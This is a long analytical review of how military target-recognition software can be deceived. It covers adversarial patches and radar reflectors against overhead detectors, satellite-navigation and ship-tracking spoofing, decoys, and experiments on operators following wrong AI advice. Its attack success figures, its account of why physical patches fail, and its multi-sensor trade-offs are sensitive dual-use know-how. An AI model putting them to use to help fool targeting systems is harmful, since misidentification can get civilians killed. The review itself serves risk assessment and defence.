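In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had trained to find cars from above. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and compared three patch placements: a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, three long strips around the car, and two strips beside it. They measured success by the fall in the "objectness" score, the detector's confidence that a box contains any object.

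| Placement | Cut in score, digital test | Cut from a random pattern, digital test | Share of score left outdoors, from about 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 0.197 to 0.343 |
| Three strips around the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 0.429 and 0.748 |
| Two strips beside the car | 67.43% | 15.66% | no outdoor result |

Outdoors, the roof sheet worked better than the strips around the car, which had worked best on a computer. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips lose their effect when the angle changes or when they are slightly out of place, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car. From a drone about 60 metres above a car park, the roof sheet reduced the score to 0.208 of its original value on a blue car, 0.509 on a grey one and 0.746 on a white one.

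Woo and Lee's outdoor figures come from an earlier paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021). Woo and Lee credit it in their table, and the scores and numbers of video frames are identical in both papers, so both report the same outdoor experiment. Woo and Lee add new digital tests, whose results roughly agree with the cuts of 71.2% on the roof and 81.4% around the car that Du and colleagues found.

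For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues on a RAND team fixed printed patterns to a Jeep in the Californian desert, laid others along its route, and hired a photographer to film it by drone, mostly from about 120 metres. The patterns had worked well when the team pasted them into images digitally, but the team found no frame in the drone footage in which a pattern worked as intended. The RAND report on the same trial mentions a weaker effect at about 30 metres, where the software drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one.

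The results probably differ because Du and colleagues knew the view from above better than Hartnett and colleagues did. Du and colleagues designed their patterns using hundreds of photographs of the street and car park where they later tested them, taken from the same heights. Hartnett and colleagues used public images of other places. One of their patterns would have been 48 metres wide at the scale of its training images, but they printed it on a sheet 1.2 metres wide. In a digital check, changing the relative size of pattern and image by about a tenth cancelled the effect.

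Shrestha and colleagues also found that success fell with height. Their simulated decal succeeded in 69.1% of cases from 19 to 30 metres and in 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. They then printed the decal, stuck it on die-cast model vehicles and photographed these from distances that imitated similar heights. The printed decal never succeeded within the simulated range, where a standard detector found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. This result is compatible with a simulated rate of 12.1%, because even if the true rate were 13.3%, there would be a 5% chance of 21 failures in a row (0.867 to the power of 21 is about 0.05).

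The same study casts doubt on success rates from tests without a control. Shrestha and colleagues repeated their simulated attacks on detectors, replacing the adversarial pattern with a plain marking of the same size. The plain marking produced between half and nine-tenths as many successes, because covering part of a vehicle makes it harder to detect whatever the covering looks like.

At military ranges, the most impressive hiding result came from a digital attack. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, worked at the Dutch research institute TNO with a public database of seven military vehicles, a pickup and an SUV. Cameras had filmed these at 1,000 to 5,000 metres, and the team used the footage up to 4,500 metres. It added one faint pattern to every video frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness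 levels. A pattern designed only on footage from 1,500 metres reduced a detector's average score at the other ranges from 0.55 to 0.07 in daytime infrared. Random noise of the same strength made almost no difference. (The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or draws false boxes. The paper's abstract gives a median cut of more than 95% across ranges, but its range-by-range figures have a median of about 90%.)

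The TNO team also designed patterns on just two of the vehicles, the SUV and a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle, and tried them on the other seven. These patterns worked well on the type of footage the team had made them for and much less well on other types.

| Footage used to design the pattern | Cut in score, daytime infrared | Cut in score, night infrared | Cut in score, visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
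| Daytime infrared | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Night infrared | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

This attack requires full knowledge of the model and access to the camera or its output stream. Van Lier and colleagues consider this unlikely on a well-protected military system, though the consequences could be severe.

### Changing a label

Danks gives the example of a turtle that software mistook for a rifle. The turtle was a physical object, 3D-printed with a special pattern. The mistake proves that software can label a harmless object as a weapon. A convoy filmed at night from a moving drone is a much harder subject.

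Most measurements of how attacks change the labels that software assigns in overhead images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed picture. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports tests of three standard white-box attacks on eight recognition models, using images from MSTAR, a US military collection that shows ten types of vehicle. The attacks altered the image files directly and, on average, succeeded in 70% to 73% of cases.

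Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack closer to what a deceiver could do in the field. They calculated where to place metal corner reflectors, which show up as bright spots on radar, on and around a vehicle. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. When the attacker did not know the angle but had full knowledge of the model, four reflectors fooled one recogniser 69.1% of the time. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on an imaging radar.

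These rates are high, but they are weak evidence of the risk to villagers. MSTAR's vehicles are nearly all military, so software that errs usually mistakes one military vehicle for another, and the attacks were designed to produce any wrong label rather than a particular one. The same is true of a small test by US Army engineers Yu and Chopra. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, they altered plastic scale models of an infantry fighting vehicle and a mortar carrier, photographed them with a smartphone, and studied how the changes degraded a neural network's performance.

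Lemeire and colleagues suggest that part of the appeal of attacking software is its "lack of tendency to escalate into physical conflicts". That is plausible when the software mistakes one tank for another or misses it altogether, but doubtful when the wrong label could prompt someone to fire a missile. They also point out that people find radar images hard to read, so the user probably depends on the software and the attacker has less need to be subtle. In the border case, an operator would be less likely to notice a trick in a radar image than in ordinary video.

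### Creating a target that is not there

Software can detect objects where there are none. Alhajjar mentions classifiers that confidently name objects in images of random noise. The clearest example in images taken from above is a side effect seen in digital tests before the desert trial, when Hartnett and colleagues' patterns produced many false boxes, most of them inside the pattern itself. With one detector trained to find Humvees, the larger pattern reduced mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while average recall, which reflects how many of the real vehicles a detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector was still finding the Humvees, so the drop in precision must have come largely from false boxes.

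In this experiment, patterns printed on paper also produced false target boxes when the team photographed them up close with a phone, but none when the camera was on the drone.

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, attacked a ship detector by darkening parts of radar images around real ships. False alarms rose from 0.043 to 1.021 per image, and the share of real ships that the detector missed rose from 4% to 41%. The researchers ran the test entirely on a computer, using 100 images, but they think a jammer could produce a similar effect. Some of the false alarms may have been misplaced boxes around real ships. A false alarm next to a real warship is much less dangerous than a ferry mistaken for a warship.

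Shrestha and colleagues also report that a version of their decal designed to cause any kind of error raised the share of background that the software labelled as vehicle from 0.2% to 0.7%.

Three studies tested false targets seen from above. Two recorded many false detections, both in digital tests, and the third recorded a very slight effect. There are probably other studies, some of them secret. None of the three made software classify a civilian vehicle as a weapon chosen in advance, and none used infrared images, although the heaters in the border case would have to fool software that analyzes them. TNO's infrared tests covered only ways to hide targets. The RAND report set aside deception with false targets because of limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference, which may help explain why most of the research is about hiding. Armed forces that pay for such research have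 an obvious interest in whether an enemy can hide its tanks from their sensors.

Data poisoning could in principle produce a chosen false label more reliably, but none of the experiments above tested it, so their results cannot show how often a poisoned target recogniser would mislabel a civilian vehicle.

### Mistakes without an attacker

The effect of an attack depends on how well the software works without one. In 2021 the US Air Force said that one of its experimental target recognisers, which was not under attack, had been right only about 25% of the time in conditions that differed from its training data.

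Later tests on other systems have found similar weaknesses. Without any attack, the detector in the TNO study had a mean average precision of 0.86 at 1,000 metres, 0.50 at 3,500 metres and 0.10 at 4,500 metres, even though the team had trained it on footage from the same database. It scored 0.83 on a self-propelled gun but only 0.37 on the pickup. The score of Woo and Lee's detector fell from 56% to 34% when they added simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light or season to images without any adversarial pattern. In the desert, the model that the RAND team had trained on satellite images often labelled the Jeep as a building.

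These scores are hard to compare with the Air Force's 25%, because mean average precision is not the share of labels that are right. But they show that distance and weather alone can lower performance as much as some of the attacks. If A's drone had fired on a convoy at 4,500 metres, investigators would have had good reason to suspect an ordinary error before looking for heaters.

Software that is already inaccurate without interference is also easier to deceive. If it confuses a Jeep with a building, a small change to its input may be enough to make it confuse a lorry with a launcher. However, an army that knows how often its software errs in new conditions is less likely to let anyone fire based on its output alone.

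### Defences

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on examples of the attacks they expect. For the RAND report, researchers trained a model to find and identify vehicles in radar images, and it reached a mean average precision of 57%. Adding a simulated corner reflector to the centre of each vehicle reduced this to 32%. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, it recovered to 56%.

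Retraining almost completely fixes the model's weakness to one known attack. However, the researchers tested the retrained model on the same kind of centred reflector, and a deceiver who knew about the retraining would try something else. To address this problem, *ARMOR* distinguishes a "transfer" attack, by someone who knows nothing of the defence, from a "defence-aware" attack, which the attacker optimises against the defence itself. A defence tested only against transfer attacks, which are weaker, may seem more secure than it is.

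Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues also measured the drawbacks of two other defences. In the first, an army could split its training data, train a model on each part, and replace the model in use if an enemy stole it. With the data split three ways, each model was so much weaker that a black-box attack reduced its accuracy to 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The second defence, shuffling the pixels of each image in a secret order, made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy when it was not under attack by 20%.

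According to FlightGlobal, DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme set out to develop a theory of why these systems are vulnerable and what would make them robust, rather than only defences against individual attacks. Draper described two practical methods: adversarial training and combining classifiers that use different kinds of data, such as camera, laser and radar. FlightGlobal's article gives no test results, so it doesn't show how much protection GARD achieved.

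The TNO table offers indirect support for using several sensors. A pattern designed on visible-light footage reduced detection in infrared by only 2% to 7%, so a second camera would often have caught the vehicle that the first one missed. But the benefit depends on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that a deceiver can fool each of two sensors 30% of the time, and that the two failures are independent:

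| Rule for reporting a target | Chance of hiding a real target | Chance of creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Report if either sensor finds one | 9% | 51% |
| Report only if both agree | 51% | 9% |

An army worried about hidden tanks will prefer the first rule, which is the worse one for villagers. A RAND proposal would analyse each image at several sizes and combine the results, so that a pattern that hides a vehicle at one size fails at another. This could involve the same trade-off, because a false target would have several chances to appear if a detection at any size were enough to raise an alert. Sensors may also fail together, since somebody who puts both heaters and reflectors under a tarpaulin is trying to fool two of them at once.

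For digital attacks such as TNO's, ordinary computer security may matter more than any change to the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that an attacker who already has access to the network will often find a conventional cyberattack on the AI system more practical than a mathematical one.

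### The case that the threat is overrated

RAND's researchers conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. An attacker rarely knows which recognition model the enemy uses, and can't control the angle or distance from which an enemy drone will view the object. The researchers estimate that a pattern meant to work at realistic surveillance distances might have to be at least as large as a football field. An army can often update its software within hours of discovering an attack, although discovering it may take much longer.

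They also calculate that if a pattern hides a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames, software processing 30 frames a second will still identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds. That is often enough for a good program to follow it.

Creating a false target requires fooling the software only often enough to trigger an alert, whereas hiding a vehicle requires fooling it in almost every frame. At 30 frames per second, an attack that works in one frame out of a hundred produces a false detection about every 3.3 seconds. That is enough if the system raises an alert after a single detection, but a flickering false target will fail if the system requires the same label to persist for several seconds. The public tests on overhead images do not show how many false frames a military system would tolerate.

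The argument that software can be repaired quickly is also weaker here. An army can tolerate losing track of a few tanks before it updates its software, but on the border a single successful attack would be enough to kill the villagers before any update.

Another reason for scepticism is motive. Hartnett and colleagues doubt that an intruder in a military network would bother to alter images, since the intruder could do much more destructive things. This argument is persuasive if the intruder wants to harm the network's owner, but a third state that wanted A to hit B's civilians would have little use for a crashed network. It would need A's drone to keep flying and A's operators to keep trusting it.

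The sceptics' strongest argument is that easier methods exist. Camouflage and decoys do much the same job as adversarial patterns without any knowledge of the model, and Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues note that some radio transmitters can insert false information anywhere in a radar image, fooling people as well as software. This is a good reason to worry less about printed patterns, but not about the lorries on the border, because whoever hid the heaters needed to know only what a rocket launcher looks like in infrared and on radar.

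## Sensor deception observed in wars and at sea

Most of the deception documented outside the laboratory requires no knowledge of machine learning. People have used false navigation signals, false ship broadcasts, dummy weapons, and car tyres on Russian airfields. These methods have mainly fooled navigation receivers, tracking websites and human analysts, and there is much less evidence that they fooled target recognition software.

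### How a false position gets onto a map

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel time of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts the time at which it sends a signal, and the receiver works out

distance to satellite = speed of light × (time of arrival − time of sending)

Three such distances give a fairly precise point on the earth, according to The Insider. A receiver also uses a fourth satellite to correct its own clock. A spoofer transmits imitation signals with altered timing, and an error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres. The imitation only has to be slightly stronger than the real signal, which is very weak because it comes from more than 20,000 kilometres away. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper from the UN's civil aviation agency,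 includes measurements by six European states. The weakest interference they list was ten times as strong as the strongest satellite signal.

Kusier (2026), in *Satellite navigation interference, intercepts and the shadow fleet*, explains that a false position spreads from a ship's receiver to its electronic chart, radar display and Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. The bridge display and the port's traffic centre may then show the ship several miles from its true position. The crew may suspect nothing until they compare the chart with the radar image or approach a port.

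A person can also create a false AIS track without interfering with a ship's receiver. AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a person with a transmitter can broadcast a false position under another ship's name. In UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack* (2021), navigation researcher Todd Humphreys is quoted as saying it is "easy to gin up a fake AIS signal" for a Royal Navy destroyer.

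A false AIS message could lead an analyst to expect a hostile ship at a certain spot, but unlike false satellite signals, it would not affect a military drone's own readings.

### Interference from the Baltic to the Black Sea

Interference has become routine for aircraft around the Baltic. The ICAO paper covers the airspace of six regions, from Poland through the Baltic states to Finland and Sweden. The share of flights affected there rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025, and passed 42% in some regions. Interference affected 122,607 flights from January to April 2025.

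National figures are hard to compare because the sources use different measures. Sweden's Transport Agency counts incidents, according to Space Daily's *Sharp rise in GPS jamming in aviation over Baltic Sea* (2025). The Lithuanian figures reported by the country's public broadcaster, LRT (2026), are numbers of aircraft. Kusier gives the share of time that two privately run stations detected interference off the Polish coast.

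| Area | What the source counts | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Six regions around the Baltic (ICAO) | Flights affected in a month | 23,438 in January 2025; 41,282 in April 2025 |
| Sweden (Space Daily) | Incidents | 55 in 2023; 733 in 2025 up to 18 August |
| Lithuania (LRT) | Aircraft affected per month, on average | More than 1,000 in the first half of 2025; about 15% fewer in the second half |
| Polish coast (Kusier) | Share of time with probable or possible interference | 11.39% in June 2026 |

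Finland's communications regulator, Traficom, recorded a clear rise in interference between February and April 2026 and detected spoofing as well as jamming. Its *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) adds that better monitoring equipment explains part of the increase over earlier years.

Lithuanian officials have also counted transmitters in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. The deputy head of the country's communications regulator said the number of spoofing antennas there had grown from three at the beginning of 2025 to 36 by May 2026, according to UNN's *Lithuania stated that Russia may be spoofing GPS signals deep within Europe*. The Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications, citing the same regulator, reported at least five sources of interference in March 2025 and 31 by October.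 The number of aircraft affected over Lithuania fell during the second half of 2025, so the number of antennas is a poor measure of their effect.

The evidence about who causes the interference is strong for aviation. The UN's telecommunication agency concluded that measurements placed the source on Russian territory, and ICAO's Assembly found Russia in violation of the main treaty on civil aviation, as the Latvian Civil Aviation Agency reports. Russia denies interfering. Responsibility is less clear at sea. Kusier describes later research that traced a substantial share of maritime interference to transmitters on ships, which investigators can almost never link to a particular actor.

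Measurements from the southern Baltic are especially relevant to the border case. GPSPatron, which makes monitoring equipment, put a receiver on a research vessel that sailed from Gdańsk between June and October 2025. UK Defence Journal reports that the receiver recorded more than four days of spoofing across June and July, including nearly 30 hours without a break. In the strongest events, someone transmitted forged GPS signals while jamming the Russian, European and Chinese satellite systems, which left a receiver with nothing to check the forgery against. An army that relies on a second sensor to expose deception has to expect an enemy to jam that sensor. GPSPatron has a commercial interest in alarming results, though it has offered its raw data for scrutiny.

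EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists the Black Sea among the areas where interference has increased since February 2022. The ICAO paper documents a spoofer in the Russian city of Rostov, north-east of the sea. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the spoofer gave false positions to 293 flights, which then broadcast more than 21,000 position reports tracing a circle around the city. In November 2024, an Air India flight from New Delhi to Amsterdam encountered spoofing near Smolensk and near Rostov before it entered European airspace.

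These figures measure navigation problems and do not cover recognition software. A flight counted as "affected" may only have had a less reliable position. The figures also come from civilian aircraft and ships, whereas many military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge. This makes it difficult to estimate from the figures how often a military drone would accept a false position.

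### Warships that were somewhere else

A false track of a warship in disputed waters is more dangerous than a lost signal, which leaves a gap on the map without implicating anyone, because the false track makes a particular state appear to have committed a provocation.

In the early hours of 19 June 2021, the website MarineTraffic showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen coming within two nautical miles of Sevastopol, Russia's naval base in occupied Crimea. A live webcam showed both ships in port in Odesa, roughly 300 kilometres away, according to Euronews (2021). The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* describes a second case soon afterwards, in which an American destroyer was shown off Crimea although it had never left port.

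Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* reports that tracking data showed nine Swedish navy ships on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021, and that the navy confirmed the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch, which monitors shipping, then searched other ships' data for the same pattern and found matching segments for nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels. It confirmed false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries by checking other sources for the ships' real locations. The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?* gives a larger total of more than a hundred warships from as many as 14 countries, which includes suspected cases.

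Days after the false track to Sevastopol, HMS Defender actually sailed near Crimea. Russia accused it of violating the Russian border and claimed to have fired warning shots, which Britain denied. *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender*, from the London defence institute RUSI, treats the false track and the real passage as separate incidents with different explanations. Someone who saw only the tracking data could easily have taken them for a single campaign of provocation. The false track could make one side more likely to believe the other was hostile before the other had done anything.

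The Russian navy was probably not fooled. Its warships had monitored the group at sea before the two ships went to Odesa, according to a US Naval Institute report in RNT Foundation's *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified*. Radar or a lookout would also have found no destroyer two miles from the base. The track was more likely to mislead people far from the coast, such as journalists, voters and perhaps some politicians, who can put pressure on a government to respond.

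Analysts disagree about who was responsible for the track. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory blames Russia in its headline. Wilson Center's *Symbolism of Military Diplomacy* describes the track as a "virtual visit" staged by the two ships themselves, in line with NATO's refusal to recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea. Ships from many other countries had similar tracks, which makes a staged visit less likely but does not identify the sender.

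### The Gulf before and during the war with Iran

Interference in the Strait of Hormuz began before the 2026 war. In June 2025, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2025), which advises merchant ships, was receiving reports of interference from the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. In October, JMIC thought increased military activity was probably causing interference in the Gulf.

The war began on 28 February 2026. The next day UKMTO (2026), a British naval office that relays warnings to merchant ships, told crews to expect satellite-navigation interference and a higher risk of "miscalculation or misidentification", particularly near military units. On 10 March JMIC (2026) reported more than 600 navigation disruptions in 24 hours, a figure best treated as a rough estimate because it drew on open-source monitoring.

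Some of the interference produced believable ship tracks. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait, whereas interference more typically makes ships appear to bunch at a single point. MarineTraffic identified the false tracks by comparing them with the ships' reported headings and with other movements at the same time. The data company Kpler added checks to filter out false crossings of the strait.

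Software can act on such data before a person checks it. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* warns of regulatory and commercial consequences when automated compliance systems misread false AIS positions. This resembles the second step of the border case, in which a machine mislabels a civilian object. But compliance software reads radio messages, while ATR software analyses images, and a wrongly flagged ship would more likely face an inquiry or a lost contract than an attack.

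The interference has risen and fallen during the war. By early May it was sporadic and weaker than in March, according to JMIC. In August, UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) found that reports of interference were still below their March peak. It judged physical attacks the greater concern, after projectiles had struck ships 16 times in a month. In November the interference grew again in the Gulf. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation while jamming was targeting up to 1,000 ships a day.

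On 22 November a supertanker that may not exist appeared on tracking sites. The signals identified it as the Khat Shekan, an Iranian ship whose name means "Line Breaker", and by the next day they placed it beyond the American naval blockade. No Iranian tanker had visibly passed the blockade since the United States reimposed it in July. The ship had no International Maritime Organization number and no record of earlier voyages, and MarineTraffic concluded that the signal was spoofed. Analysts quoted in gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) suspected that Tehran was showing how much it could still disrupt monitoring of the oil trade.

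American forces fire on ships that try to break the blockade. Al-Monitor's *US military says it disabled cargo vessel in Gulf of Oman* (2026) reports that on 7 November an aircraft disabled a cargo vessel that was leaving the region after visiting an Iranian port. By 11 November, American forces had disabled five merchant ships and redirected nearly 150. An aircraft sent to stop a phantom tanker would find no ship there, but a real ship that broadcast a false position, or whose identity someone had copied, would be in more danger.

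Even so, the enforcement procedure offers protection that the border case lacks, because each exchange with a crew is a chance to discover a mistake. US forces question ships by radio, and before the aircraft fired on 7 November, they told the crew to leave the parts of the ship it was about to hit. The operator in the border case has about a minute and cannot speak to the drivers.

Documents from JMIC and UKMTO describe deception and attacks in the same waters, but the link between them is hard to establish. JMIC's 12 November update lists four new attacks on tankers without explaining how the attackers chose those ships, and neither these entries nor UKMTO's August overview traces an attack to a false position. JMIC also notes that Iranian attacks and harassment fell particularly on ships that kept AIS switched on, so broadcasting an accurate position may have put those crews in more danger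 than broadcasting a false one.

### Dummy aircraft and car tyres

Ukraine says it has tricked Russia into firing expensive missiles at cheap decoys. In July 2024 its air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, published footage that he said showed Russian Iskander-M ballistic missiles hitting mock-ups of aircraft and air defence systems. He said the strikes took place at an airfield near Kryvyi Rih and in the Yuzhne area, near Odesa, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ukraine says it fooled Russia into striking fake planes* (2024).

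If Oleshchuk's account is right, a false target attracted a real strike, as in the border case. People normally give a ballistic missile its coordinates before launch, so the dummies most likely deceived a reconnaissance drone's crew or the analysts who studied its pictures. The account does not mention recognition software. The setting also helped, because anyone looking at an airfield expects to see aircraft. A convoy of lorries on a border road would look less suspicious, unless the army watching it already expected rocket launchers.

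The tyres on Russian bombers are a clearer case of deception aimed at machine vision. Satellite images from August 2023 showed tyres on the wings and upper fuselage of aircraft at Engels air base. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres were meant to confuse weapons that find their target by matching images (The War Zone, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*). Such a weapon compares the view from its camera with a stored picture of the target. The Defense Post quotes Moore as saying that "a lot of computer vision models" would struggle to identify a plane with tyres on its wings.

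The remark is good evidence of what the Russians intended, but it doesn't identify any missile that missed because of the tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* had earlier called the tyres' effectiveness unknown and suggested that they might break up an aircraft's infrared signature. Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* also emphasises heat over visual appearance, because the Storm Shadow cruise missile uses a thermal camera in its final approach.

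The laboratory tests with plain markings make it plausible that such a crude covering works, though they too were about hiding a real vehicle.

The Iskander footage and the tyres do not show whether AI-guided drones mistake false targets for real ones. An attack by a drone that chose its own targets would be a more direct test. If it dived on a plywood rocket launcher while nobody was steering, it would show that a working weapon's software had misidentified a target.

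### Deception that stays hidden

The false tracks became public because they contained mistakes that outsiders could check. Webcam footage contradicted the track to Sevastopol, the phantom tanker had no registration number, and the ships near Hormuz reported headings that did not fit their apparent courses. A more careful deceiver would avoid such mistakes. Kusier considers the most dangerous spoofing at sea to be a shift in position too small to raise doubts but large enough to take a ship out of its channel. Lists of known incidents probably miss many such cases.

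Governments also have reasons to exaggerate or conceal deception. Ukraine could embarrass Russia and make Russian crews doubt genuine targets by publishing the Iskander footage, but it also risked teaching them to recognise dummies. An army that has wasted a missile on a dummy would rather announce that it destroyed an aircraft. If an army discovers a weakness in an enemy's software, it will want to keep the discovery secret until it can make use of it.

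Measurements of a signal reveal little about its purpose. Traficom attributes the interference in Finland to jamming that Russia uses to protect its own important sites, but acknowledges that its monitoring does not indicate intent. Its *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* calls this kind of jamming "self-protection", and the airliners that the jamming disrupts may not be its target.

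Even excellent physical evidence can leave intent unclear. On the night of 29 July 2026, an armed Russian cruise missile crossed into Poland and fell on open ground, injuring nobody. Investigators used the fragments to identify its type and when and where Russia had built it. Kusier reports that Vice Admiral Ewa Skoog Haslum, head of operations in the Swedish armed forces, cited the missile as an example of how hard it is to interpret information. At the time, nobody could say whether it had gone off course or Russia was testing its neighbours' response.

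Most of the deceivers whose motives are known wanted to protect military equipment or conceal a cargo. The false warship tracks are the closest to the border case, because they made warships appear to be acting provocatively when the ships were somewhere else. But the tracks misrepresented where warships were and did not make civilians look like a military target.

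## Experiments on operators given wrong AI advice

In the border case, the operator can stop the strike by refusing to believe the label. Psychologists, doctors and political scientists have tested whether people reject false information in this way by giving them wrong advice that supposedly came from a machine and recording how often they followed it. The rates range from about 8% among American army cadets to about 80% among inexperienced radiologists. The tasks differed too much for an average to be meaningful, but comparing them gives some idea of when a reviewer is likely to catch a false label.

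Most of these experiments measure automation bias. Some also test for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. Training operators to doubt the software could reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put volunteers in charge of a simulated armed drone. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children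 and of the damage from a drone strike, and explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. The robot acknowledged that it could be wrong, but its advice was in fact random.

In the first experiment, 135 university students did the task in a laboratory. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second experiment, 423 people did the same task online. They reversed 67.3% of their identifications, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The researchers had expected a humanlike robot to be more persuasive, but the difference was small. The humanoid changed people's minds 67.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, which looks much more like military software.

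Changing an answer after a second opinion can be reasonable in a hard memory test, and the participants could not discover that the robot's advice was worthless because nobody told them whether their answers were right. But the figures from the first experiment imply that they gave up about 53% of their correct answers when the robot disagreed, so they were doing much more than correcting lapses of memory.

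In both experiments, people were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than "civilian" to "enemy". In the first, the odds of reversing an identification were about 1.6 times as high after a first answer of "enemy", and the odds of reversing the decision about the missile were about twice as high. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to do harm than by bad advice to refrain from it. This is mildly reassuring for the border case, where the operator receives advice to do harm.

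The main weakness is that the task tested memory. Participants could not look at the symbol again, and they rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. The researchers chose this difficulty so that people would feel unsure but not completely lost. The operator on the border, by contrast, has live video and can look for a child on a tailgate. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with trained personnel.

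### One false cue for the whole team

In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), participants could see the objects they were judging. The seventeen participants wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone flying 25 metres above open country. As each object came into view, a targeting frame appeared over it, red if the AI judged it a target and blue if not. Participants knew that the AI made mistakes, and had 2.5 seconds to judge the object themselves. In half the sessions, the researchers halved the light and lowered the sun to imitate night.

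In dim light, when the colour of the frame was wrong, the average participant was right 43.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams. An eight-person majority vote was right 99.0% of the time when the frame was right, but only 42.6% of the time when it was wrong, no better than the average participant.

All eight had seen the same false cue. A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters only if they are right more than half the time, and the cue had pushed them below that. Eight voters with independent errors, each with a 43.5% chance of being right, would have done even worse, at about 36%. Reviewers who had not seen the coloured frame might have helped, but the experiment included none.

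Baker and colleagues' result shows only that adding people to a majority vote is a poor safeguard. They did not test a veto, and armies do not usually vote before a strike. In the border case, the operator needs permission, so a second person can veto the attack. If two reviewers each accept a false label 56.5% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept it 32% of the time. If every picture that fools one reviewer also fools the other, the figure stays at 56.5%.

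Participants' confidence ratings did not help much either. Even when participants reported very high confidence, they were right only about 58% of the time under false cues in dim light. Giving more weight to more confident members raised the accuracy of the eight-person vote to 54.4%.

These results come from only seventeen participants, who never spoke to one another. The simulation combined them into 24,310 different eight-person teams. The figures also mix two kinds of AI mistake, marking harmless objects as targets and marking real targets as harmless, and only the first kind matches the border case. The participants could not steer the aircraft for a better look, as real operators usually can.

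### Cadets and civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or to an enemy. Part of the aircraft was hidden, and participants had up to ten seconds to answer. They then received a suggestion, which was right half the time, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

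The predicted rate of switching after advice from the AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. People who had done well in the practice rounds also switched less.

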